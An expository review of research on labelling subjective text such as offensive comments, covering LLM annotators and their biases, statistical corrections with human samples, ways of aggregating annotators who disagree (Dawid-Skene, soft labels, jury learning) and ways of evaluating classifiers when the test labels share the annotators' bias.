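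A team can also ask a model to predict how many members of a group would object to a text. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 comments and measured accuracy against the answers of at least 50 people from each group. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own labels, and more accurate than one person's guess about the group.

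That is a lower bar than it may sound. If a share *p* of the group would object, the average of *k* labels has a typical error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

With *p* at 0.5, this error is 25 percentage points for four labels and 7 for 50. A model can therefore replace a handful of annotators and still be far from the group's view, and querying it again helps little because it mostly repeats its error. Amin and colleagues also found that longer reasoning could make models' estimates worse, apparently because the models began to apply a rule for toxicity instead of predicting opinions. People still did better than models in a test of how well annotators detect differences between groups.

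Models may miss the views of some groups more than others. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined cases where a model gave a text a rating that no human annotator had chosen. Across four content moderation datasets, the four models they tested differed systematically from annotators in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the larger models were more confident in the ratings that no annotator shared. The researchers suspect that the models' pretraining text is the cause, but they did not test this. The models were all small and from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

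### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Researchers often use labels to compare groups of texts, for example to see whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, checked 2,361 comparisons of this kind, using 37 annotation tasks, 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only the model's labels or only the human labels showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

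The best models had an error rate of about 31%, with equal weight given to comparisons with and without a real difference. The smallest models had a rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that random labels produced. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the comparisons where none existed, and at least one reversed the difference in 68.3% of the comparisons where it was real. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that come from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them.

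A simple case shows why high accuracy did not prevent these errors. Suppose exactly 20% of comments are offensive on each of two sites, and a model flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of harmless comments on the first site and 7% on the second, perhaps because the second site's users swear more. The model labels about 96% of all comments correctly, but it flags 22.4% of comments on the first site and 25.6% on the second. With 2,000 comments from each site, that false difference is statistically significant.

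Baumann and colleagues tested models of GPT-4o's generation. Current models probably do better, but the problem remains. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two model annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of texts, and Reiter and colleagues found large differences between task designs with models as recent as GPT-5.4. Some of the 31% also comes from comparisons so close to the significance threshold that a new set of human labels might have reversed them too.

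Baumann and colleagues found no link between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often models' labels for it led to wrong conclusions. They had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so their models' errors were mostly on texts that people found clear. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding that models and people struggle with the same texts. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and to report every combination they try.

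### Correcting a model with a random human sample

A team can correct a model's lean without finding out what causes it. The model labels every text, people label a random sample, and the difference between their labels in the sample shows how far off the model is:

corrected share = model's share over all texts + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 30% of 100,000 comments offensive. In a random sample of 500, people label 22% offensive and the model labels 29%. The model's figure is 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for all the comments is 30 − 7 = 23%. The sample has to be random so that the model's average error in it differs from its average error elsewhere only by chance. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning extend this correction to comparisons between groups, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large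 Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists Python and R packages for both.

The model's labels can make the estimate more precise. Without them, the estimate from the 500 human labels would have a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of the sampled comments and misses another 3%. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of √((0.13 − 0.07²) / 500), or about 1.6 points. Adding the model's 100,000 labels improves precision as much as adding about 190 human labels would. If the model were wrong on 20% of comments, split evenly between wrong flags and misses, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone.

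Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found this problem with three current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On hate speech and protest reports, the simple correction with yes-or-no labels had a larger error than human labels alone for all three. Keeping the probabilities that the models assigned to each category reduced the error in every case. When Wang and Li also used the human sample to learn how far to rely on the model, the error was 8% to 21% lower than with human labels alone, on these two datasets and a third dataset of news sentences. Collecting 20% to 60% more human labels would reduce the error by roughly the same amount.

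Baumann and colleagues found correction less useful. It brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but it missed many more real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Their test favours human labels, however, because the human-labelled sample could make up as much as 70% of the texts that defined the right answer, a much larger share than a team with millions of comments would ever label.

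Correcting the total doesn't correct the labels on individual comments. In the example, each comment had a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample. If the model flagged a sampled comment and a person cleared it, the formula behind these methods would give that comment a corrected value of 1 + 200 × (0 − 1) = −199. Such values average out to the right share, but they aren't useful for judging individual comments. A classifier trained on the model's original labels will still learn the model's bias. The overall correction can also be wrong for a less common dialect, so the team has to sample that dialect more heavily to measure the model's error on it.

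The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If the people labelling the sample had seen the model's suggestions, the gap between their share and the model's might have shrunk from 7 points to 2, and the corrected share would be 28%. Crowdworkers' own biases also pass into the estimate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction. Experts relabel a random part of the human sample, and the method uses the difference between their labels and the crowdworkers' to correct the human share. It then uses the corrected human share to correct the model's. If the experts' share were 4 points lower than the crowdworkers', the estimate would fall from 23% to 19%.

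Experts can spend most of their time on texts that divided the crowdworkers, as long as every text in the human sample has a known chance of review. If experts never looked at texts on which the crowdworkers agreed, they would miss the errors that crowdworkers share. When the crowdworkers' labels were informative, the method's error in simulations was 10% to 17% lower than that of a correction using only the experts' labels. Chew and Williams define the right answer on subjective tasks as whatever the experts' procedure would produce, so any bias in that procedure stays in the estimate.

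## Diagnosing and combining labels that disagree

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, the text is unclear, or they hold different opinions. A team should handle each cause differently, but can't tell them apart from a single round of labels.

### Four sources of disagreement

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew and colleagues split disagreement into four parts:

- Difficulty of the text (β_j): "Oh, that's just perfect" may be sincere or bitter, and without context nobody can label it reliably.
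- An annotator's tendency (ρ_i): somebody may agree that sarcasm can be offensive but regularly fail to notice it.
- A momentary slip (σ_ijt), such as Chloe's mistake at the end of her shift.
- A differing interpretation (δ_ij), as when Ana hears contempt and Ben hears banter.

An annotator's tendencies and interpretations both persist from one week to the next, so asking the annotator to label the same item again can't separate them. The two differ in whether the annotator would stand by the label on reflection, as Ben would and the person who missed the sarcasm would not.

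Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in writing. Two months later they judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

The researchers then analysed the labels under two definitions of truth. Under the first, each item had one right label, the one with the most approving judgements, and any other label was an error. Under the second, a label was an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The table shows the paper's estimates converted into error rates for a typical case and for a text, or an annotator, one standard deviation more error-prone than average.

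| What counts as an error | Typical case | More error-prone text | More error-prone annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the group's label | 18% | 32% | 23% |
| Rejecting one's own label later | 7% | 8% | 21% |

Errors depended mostly on the text when answers were compared with the group's label, but almost entirely on the annotator when they were compared with the annotator's own later judgement. Texts for which the annotators had accepted more than one label had nine times the odds of an error by the first measure, but about a third lower odds by the second. Annotators seem to have stood by their answers to texts that others read differently.

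Chew and colleagues also analysed who approved whose labels. Approval was about 90% in a typical case. It varied a great deal with the judge's strictness and with the text, and about half as much with the pairing of judge and annotator. They conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A strict judge doesn't necessarily interpret texts differently, and the pairings, which are a more direct sign of shared interpretation, mattered less than strictness did. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut. Four annotators are too few to show how much people vary in general. The study also measured slips indirectly, by scoring each label without and then with its explanation rather than by having anyone label the same text twice. Still, the result shows that a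 team's diagnosis can depend on what it chooses to count as an error.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts were 50 items from each of four datasets, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, and no individual did so more than 81.5% of the time. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers had found consistency of 74.5%.

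The figures for offensive language allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from this instability. Suppose each worker has a settled answer to every post and departs from it with probability *e* each time. Two answers from one worker match if both are settled answers or both are departures:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.744

This gives an *e* of about 0.15. Two workers with identical views would also match only 74.4% of the time. Different workers matched 68.3% of the time, so about 26 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement could have arisen without any difference in their views. That share would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, because these posts were chosen for being contested and some workers may not have had a settled view on them.

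Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that relabelling would also show why people disagree. If annotators disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, that would suggest the text was subjective. If they also contradicted themselves, that would suggest it was ambiguous. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They barely agreed with each other on two of the four tasks (kappas of 0.02 and 0.11), and their final categories had no significant relation to how consistent the annotators had been. Relabelling can therefore measure how stable labels are, but a team still needs to ask annotators for their reasons.

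### Majority vote

Majority vote, the simplest way to combine labels, assumes that annotators are equally reliable and that most of them are right about most texts. It discards how large the majority was and who disagreed.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels. If different annotators label two comments containing the same phrase, one majority may find it offensive and the other may not. Suppose eight of a site's ten annotators object to a phrase, and three of the ten, picked at random, label each comment containing it. On average, the two who don't object will both be picked for one comment in 15, and that comment will be labelled harmless. The majority labels give a model trained on them no way to explain this exception, although every annotator was consistent.

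Some teams avoid the problem by dropping texts on which annotators disagree, but this can remove the examples the classifier is meant to find. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a test set of 1,231 Reddit posts that trained annotators had labelled for misogyny. The annotators were unanimous on 1,061 posts, none of which was labelled misogynistic. All of the roughly 100 posts labelled misogynistic were among the 170 on which they disagreed.

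### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A method named after the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979, gives reliable annotators more influence without needing to know the right answers. It assumes that each text has one true category and estimates two rates for every annotator *j*: *b_j*, how often they flag offensive texts, and *a_j*, how often they flag harmless ones. If μ is the share of texts that are offensive, and *s_j* is 1 when annotator *j* flags a text and 0 otherwise, the probability of a particular set of labels is

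μ · Π *b_j*^*s_j* (1 − *b_j*)^(1 − *s_j*) + (1 − μ) · Π *a_j*^*s_j* (1 − *a_j*)^(1 − *s_j*)

where Π means multiplying over all the annotators. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that labels from three informative annotators can be enough to recover these rates, provided that their errors are independent once the true category is fixed.

The usual procedure alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets out:

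1. Treat provisional labels, such as the majority's, as true and count how often each annotator flags each category.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each text is offensive.

The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A later method called GLAD also estimates how difficult each text is. It models the probability that annotator *m* labels text *i* correctly as 1/(1 + exp(−α_m β_i)), where α_m is the annotator's ability and β_i is how easy the text is.

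Dawid–Skene works well when annotators have different weaknesses and a right answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated labels from 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. In one version, annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true label 88.1% of the time and majority vote 79.4%. Its advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points in a version without the two bad annotators.

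### One hundred posts and ten annotators

The same method can go badly wrong when annotators share a bias. Suppose ten annotators label 100 posts:

| | 20 offensive posts | 20 harmless dialect posts | 60 plainly harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight annotators | Flag | Flag | Don't flag |
| Two careful annotators | Flag | Don't flag | Don't flag |

Dawid–Skene looks for the explanation that makes these labels most probable. If the eight are right, 40 posts are offensive. The eight then make no mistakes, and the two careful annotators each miss half of the offensive posts. The log-likelihood, meaning the logarithm of the probability of all the labels, is

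40 log 0.4 + 60 log 0.6 + 2 × 40 log 0.5 ≈ −123

If the two careful annotators are right, 20 posts are offensive, and the eight each wrongly flag 20 of the 80 harmless ones:

20 log 0.2 + 80 log 0.8 + 8 × (20 log 0.25 + 60 log 0.75) ≈ −410

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, so the method treats the eight annotators' labels as correct. It labels every dialect post offensive with complete certainty and estimates the two careful annotators' sensitivity at 50%, meaning that they appear to catch only half of the offensive posts.

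This result comes from assuming that annotators make errors independently. If each of the eight independently flagged a quarter of harmless posts, all eight would flag a given harmless post about once in 65,000 times. Two annotators who each missed half of the offensive posts would both miss a given one a quarter of the time, which is far more likely. In reality, the eight made the same mistake because none of them knew the dialect. Overlapping lists of swear words cause the same problem in Snorkel.

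With ten annotators, at least six would have to be careful for the method to adopt their labels, because an even split favours those who flag dialect.

If the two careful annotators missed offensive posts at random, they would disagree on about 20 of the 40 posts that the method calls offensive. They never disagree, so their errors can't be independent. The team can therefore tell from the labels that something is wrong with the model, but not which group is right.

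Reference labels from an expert can settle that if the method estimates a separate false-alarm rate for dialect posts. Suppose an expert labels 19 of the 20 dialect posts harmless. With a single false-alarm rate for all harmless posts, the log-likelihood would still be slightly higher if the last dialect post were labelled offensive (−408) than if it were labelled harmless (−410). *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes versions of the method in which annotators' error rates can differ between groups. With a separate rate for dialect posts, the expert's labels would show that the eight annotators flag harmless dialect posts every time, so their flags on dialect posts are not evidence of offence. Without any expert labels, separate rates wouldn't help, because all 20 dialect posts have the same pattern of labels, which fits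 "all offensive" and "all harmless" equally well.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and object to this approach. They call it a fallacy to see annotators as "noisy sensors" whose biases statistics can remove, because a statistical model may mistake a minority's view for error. The example of the 100 posts supports them, but their argument is weaker for product names, where an annotator who labels soap as food has made an error.

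### Training on the spread of labels

Soft labels preserve the disagreement between annotators instead of reducing it to a single label. In the example, the target is 1 for offensive posts, 0.8 for harmless dialect posts and 0 for the rest. The model can then learn that dialect posts are contested, which it can't learn from the labels produced by majority vote or Dawid–Skene.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on two text datasets and one of images. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it. To score the predictions, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted shares *q* are from the annotators' shares *p*:

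D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p_c* log(*p_c* / *q_c*)

If annotators split 60 to 40, a prediction of 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.31 from that split, and a prediction of 65 to 35 has a divergence of 0.005. Soft labels reduced the average divergence by 16% for politeness ratings and 13% for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's headline figure of a 32% reduction matches only its result for the image dataset. Accuracy stayed at 52.0% for politeness and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for the sentence task.

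The lower divergence is expected, because training on soft labels minimises cross-entropy, which equals this divergence plus a constant that the model can't change. Accuracy is a fairer test, and the figures suggest that keeping the spread of labels doesn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 comparison in which two simple strategies, soft labels and treating each annotator's label as a separate training example, beat more complex ones. It adds that such scores measure how well a model matches the distribution of human answers, not whether it makes good decisions.

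A team whose software accepts only yes-or-no labels can draw one annotator's label at random each time the model goes through the data. According to *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), this gives the same training objective, on average, as using soft labels.

Soft labels assume that every label deserves equal weight. If the annotator pool is lopsided, the shares are too, which is the problem that PAIR tries to correct. Gruber and colleagues also warn that work on soft labels tends to overlook the errors mixed in with genuine differences. If 80% of people find a post offensive and each label has a 15% chance of being a slip, the expected soft label is

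0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

Annotators' accidental errors push every soft label towards the middle, so texts look more contested than they are. Collecting more labels per text doesn't remove this distortion, but the team can estimate it by asking annotators to label some texts a second time.

Soft labels also discard information about who disagreed. A target of 0.8 looks the same whether the other 20% of annotators speak the text's dialect or weren't paying attention.

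### Predicting each annotator separately

A model can keep that information by learning to predict each annotator's label. Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments and *ACTOR* both used this design. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested three versions of it, all built on BERT. One trains a separate model for every annotator, which is slow and leaves some models with few examples. The other two each use one shared model of the text, with a separate output for each annotator. Their training loss counts only existing labels, so annotators don't need to label every text.

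The researchers tested these versions on detecting hate speech in the Gab posts described earlier and six emotions in Reddit comments labelled by 82 people. To compare them with a model trained on majority labels, they took a majority vote of the labels predicted for each annotator. The version with a separate final layer for each annotator matched or beat the majority-label model on all seven tasks. The spread of its predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard uncertainty measures did, so a site could use it to send contested comments to a moderator.

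With this design, a text's label no longer depends on which annotators happened to be assigned to it, because the model predicts every annotator's label for every text. But if the final label is decided by majority vote, the minority is still overruled. In the 100-post example, eight outputs would flag a dialect post and two would not, so the post would be flagged.

The design also depends on each person labelling consistently and often enough for a model to learn their habits. Yin and colleagues tried to make better use of limited labels by borrowing a technique from recommendation systems. *AnnoBERT* builds a profile of each annotator from their past labels, much as a film site infers a viewer's taste. They report an advantage on posts that divided annotators, but their model predicts the combined label of the people who labelled each post. A site using it on a new, unlabelled comment would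 have to choose whose profiles to use.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes that choice explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each of thousands of annotators would rate a comment's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or members of particular racial or political groups. The system draws annotators who match, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this for 100 juries. The verdict is the median of those averages, and a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

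The jury model's predictions differed from an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave one answer for everybody, and 0.81 for a version given annotators' groups but not their identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics help little in predicting a particular person's judgements. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model's average error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators.

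Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and 16 of the designs were usable. The share of non-white jurors in these designs was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, which was 74% white. Using these juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. The original annotators had disagreed more about those comments than about the others.

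That figure combines the effect of choosing a different jury with the effect of changing the prediction method, because the researchers compared the moderators' juries with the standard classifier. When both methods were tested against the same annotators' average rating, the jury model had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some decisions would therefore probably have changed even if the moderators had copied the composition of the original pool. Running the jury model with that composition would have provided a cleaner comparison.

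The jury's makeup can also vary by topic. In the paper's example, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women for posts about #MeToo and to Black jurors for posts about Black Lives Matter. The system can then search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. If a small change is enough, the decision depends heavily on how someone chose to make up the jury.

### Grouping annotators who agree

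Jury learning needs to know which groups annotators belong to. When a team has only anonymous identification numbers, it can instead group people by how they label. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this in four steps:

1. Calculate the agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts that both labelled, using kappa in most cases.
2. Treat 1 minus that figure as the distance between them, and use a standard clustering program to form a small number of groups, usually three.
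3. Take a majority vote within each group.
4. Train a model with one output per group, and let the groups vote on the final label.

This gives the model more data for each output. In one dataset, on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators labelled 46% of the texts and another labelled only 4%.

In the 100-post example, kappa is 1 within each set of annotators and about 0.55 between the two sets, so the program would put the eight annotators in one group and the two in the other. With one vote per group, an eight-to-two majority becomes a tie. Belay and colleagues prefer an odd number of groups to avoid ties, but the number also determines how much weight a minority gets. The method assumes that people who label alike share a perspective, although they may only share a misunderstanding of the guidelines. Giving each group a single vote also hides any disagreement inside it.

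The researchers tested the approach on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, using 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. On hate speech, the version with a separate output layer per group had an average F1 of 73.9 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for majority vote. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because some of the majority-vote models appear to give every text the most common label. In the sentiment data for Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of texts are neutral. A classifier that labelled every text neutral would have an F1 of 79.5 for neutral and 0 for the other two categories. That averages 26.5, which is exactly what the majority-vote model scored. On English hate speech, labelling every post harmless would score about 47.5, and the majority-vote model scored 47.4.

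The gains were smaller where the majority-vote model worked. On Amharic hate speech, for example, it scored 71.6, and the best group-based model scored 73.0. Grouping looks more useful when compared with one output per annotator. Only 15 datasets had enough annotators for grouping to make a difference, but separate layers for groups did better than separate layers for individuals on 11 of them. All these scores treat majority labels as the right answers, so preserving a minority's view does not improve a method's score.

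### A shared test of learning from disagreement

A shared competition makes it easier to compare approaches. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third round of Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, but not offensive language, which had featured in the previous round. Teams could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's own label, or both.

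The irony data came closest to an ordinary labelling project, with 506 annotators and about five labels per text. The best system's predicted label shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 when predicting the same shares for every text. With only five labels per text, chance alone can easily move a share by 20 points, so much of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

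Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The best system was wrong about 28.9% of annotators' irony labels, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. On the paraphrase and sentence tasks, the winning system's errors were less than half those of the simple guess. But the same four people had labelled nearly everything in those datasets, and the leading systems used the annotators' written explanations as well as their labels.

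The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's labels first, then added up the predictions to get the shares. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographics made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well any system would predict a new person's labels.

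### Keeping disagreement and still making a decision

Keeping separate labels is most useful when a minority of annotators knows something the majority doesn't. In the 100-post example, soft labels let a site set its threshold at 0.9, which flags the offensive posts but not the dialect posts. No threshold can do that once a majority vote has given both kinds of post the same label. A team that stores every annotator's label can still calculate a majority later, but it can't recover the individual labels from the majority.

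A threshold does not work for every kind of post. Suppose only the two careful annotators recognise a coded threat, as the Chicago experts recognised insults that other readers missed. The post's soft label is 0.2, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every dialect post. The site would instead have to give those two annotators' labels more weight on both kinds of post, which requires knowing who they are and deciding to trust them.

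Sometimes the team shouldn't preserve disagreement. If a site's policy says dialect isn't offensive, the eight annotators who labelled it offensive have misapplied the policy, and a soft label of 0.8 gives their mistake most of the weight. The people who wrote the policy need to correct those labels, because none of the methods for combining labels takes the policy into account.

Even where several views are legitimate, a moderation system has to hide a comment or leave it up. Munir and colleagues want annotation to map the range of human experience instead of looking for one right answer. That would give a site better information, but someone must still set the threshold or pick the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a person could fill a jury with racists, deliberately or by accident, and that a company could blame its jury for decisions it doesn't want to defend. They recommend publishing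 the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. Doing this well may require sensitive information about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, and the researchers warn that it could leak.

Sending contested comments to a human moderator doesn't avoid the choice either. If one person settles them all, the site has in effect chosen that person's judgement over everyone else's for the comments on which people disagree most.

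## Testing the classifier when the test labels share the bias

Teams usually test a classifier on labelled texts held out of training. The test shows whether the classifier labels new texts as its annotators would, even if those labels are wrong. If the training and test labels come from the same pool of annotators, a classifier that copies the pool's bias will score better than one that avoids it.

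Of the 100 posts in the earlier example, the majority vote labels 40 as offensive. Twenty of these break the site's policy, and the other 20 are harmless posts in a dialect that eight of the ten annotators misread. A classifier that flags exactly these 40 is 100% accurate against the majority labels, while one that flags only the 20 that break the policy is 80% accurate and appears to miss half of the abuse. Measured against the policy, the first classifier is 80% accurate and the second is 100% accurate. Adding more test posts labelled the same way would not correct the ranking, and would make the team more confident in it.

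Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, traces this problem to the usual assumption that every text has a single right label and that variation between annotators is noise. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) describes a similar problem in testing programs that pick out names in text. Most of these tests require an exact match with the original annotation, so they may count an answer as wrong even when it is close enough. To learn more than whether an answer matches, a team needs information that the original labels don't contain.

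### Annotators kept out of training

One option is to test on labels from people who supplied none of the training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets in which crowdworkers had written sentences or questions. A few workers wrote most of the material, and one person wrote 24% of the roughly 5,500 science questions in OpenBookQA.

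The researchers chose five groups of five annotators for each dataset. For each group, they trained BERT on the dataset without that group's examples, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the group's examples for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it was lower in five of the ten comparisons.

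Some people may simply write harder questions. To check, the researchers took the five writers with the most questions in each dataset. For one writer at a time, they moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data and removed other questions to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, which shouldn't have happened if the questions were merely hard. In the third and largest dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

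The effect is probably smaller for an ordinary text classifier. These workers wrote the texts, and BERT could often recognise the most productive writers from their style. Annotators who only label texts don't leave their own style in them, but a classifier could still learn one annotator's habits if that person labelled every post on a certain topic.

New annotators also reveal little if they share the old ones' bias. If the team picks two of its ten annotators at random to label the test posts, there is a 62% chance that both misread the dialect, in which case the classifier that copies the majority will again score 100%. The chance of picking the two careful annotators is only 2%. The team therefore needs to find test annotators elsewhere, such as through another recruitment service or in the community that speaks the dialect.

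### Error rates for each group

A team that knows the dialect of each post can calculate error rates separately for each dialect. Sap and colleagues did this and found that a classifier with higher overall accuracy on African American English also wrongly flagged far more of the harmless tweets in that dialect.

But a classifier that copies its annotators perfectly makes no errors when tested against their labels. On the 100 posts, the classifier that labels the dialect posts inoffensive appears to miss every offensive post in the dialect. A team that used these figures to choose the fairer classifier would therefore choose the one that copies its annotators' mistake.

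The team can compare the share of posts flagged in each group without any labels. The copying classifier flags all 20 disputed dialect posts and 25% of the other 80. A gap like that is a reason to check for bias, though it could also come from a real difference between the posts or from how the team collected them.

Small groups need their own sample for testing as well as training. For example, a false positive rate of 20% measured on 45 harmless dialect posts has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

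### Paired sentences and functional tests

Paired sentences add a different kind of information, namely someone's judgement that two texts deserve the same label. Suppose a fluent speaker rewrites each of the 20 dialect posts in standard English without changing its meaning. If the copying classifier flags every original but none of the rewrites, it has failed 20 times, and we can count those failures without defining "offensive". Törnberg's test of language models used pairs in this way.

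A classifier that flags everything or nothing would pass such a test, so the team still needs to measure accuracy. Some posts also have no fair equivalent. For example, if a rewrite replaces a reclaimed slur with a neutral word, a different score may be reasonable under some policies.

Functional tests also specify the right answer for each text. The best known for this subject is HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 3,728 short posts in 29 tests, each checking one ability. One test uses reclaimed slurs, and another uses posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A classifier with good overall accuracy can fail one of these tests badly, and the team can learn from the failure what kind of example the training data may lack.

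The right answers in HateCheck follow its writers' definition of hate speech, so a site with a different policy would have to change some of them. The posts are also short and simple, so passing is weak evidence of performance on real comments. A functional test can only cover mistakes its writers have thought of. The eight annotators who misread the dialect, for example, would not have thought to include harmless posts written in that dialect.

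### Relabelling and appeals

The most direct check is to have people outside the original annotator pool relabel some of the test posts. Whom to ask depends on the reference standard, as with the original annotators. The new annotators shouldn't see the classifier's answers, which could influence theirs.

To choose between two classifiers, the team needs to relabel only the posts on which the classifiers disagree. In the example, they disagree on 20 of the 100 posts, and the other 80 can't affect which is more accurate. If speakers of the dialect judge 17 of the 20 harmless and 3 offensive, the classifier that clears dialect posts is ahead by (17 − 3)/100, or 14 percentage points. To learn how accurate either classifier is overall, the team must also relabel a random sample of the posts on which the classifiers agree, since both could be wrong about the same post.

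If the category requires expertise, a second, separately trained panel of experts can label the test posts too. If a classifier scored 90% against the first panel and 78% against the second, the team would know that the 90% depended heavily on who did the labelling, though not which panel was right.

Once a classifier is in use, successful appeals against its decisions provide evidence from outside the test set, but they can mislead because some people appeal more readily than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly hides 300 comments in one dialect and 100 in another. If people appeal 5% of the decisions in the first dialect and 20% in the second, and moderators decide every appeal correctly, 15 appeals will succeed for the first dialect and 20 for the second. Judged by successful appeals, the classifier will seem to treat the first dialect slightly better, even though it made three times as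 many mistakes there.

Appeals also provide almost no information about abuse that the classifier missed, because the people who wrote those comments have no reason to complain. A site can fix both problems by having moderators review a random sample of hidden and visible comments. But if the moderators misread the dialect too, they will confirm the classifier's mistakes.

### Scoring against each annotator's settled view

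So far, every accuracy score has compared the classifier with one right answer per text. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead gave each annotator their own right answer. They called it the primary label, meaning the label that person would choose most often if they labelled the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers.

Datasets rarely contain enough repeated labels to find each person's primary label directly, so the researchers estimated the share of annotators who held each view:

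1. They grouped comments by how divided the annotators were and measured how often people in each group of comments contradicted themselves when they saw the same comment twice. Call this rate *r*.
2. They converted *r* into the chance *e* that a single label departs from the person's primary label, using the same equation as the earlier estimate from Abercrombie and colleagues' figures.
3. They removed the effect of these departures from the observed share *p*. With two categories, the corrected share is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), or zero if that is negative.
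4. They drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and scored the classifier's answer against all ten.

In one group of comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an *e* of about 0.176. If 60% of annotators called such a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%.

The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, each rated by 4 to 10 people, with about 100,000 repeated labels. They scored a real classifier and an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer. In the table, precision is the share of "toxic" flags that match the test labels, and recall is the share of "toxic" test labels that the classifier finds. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

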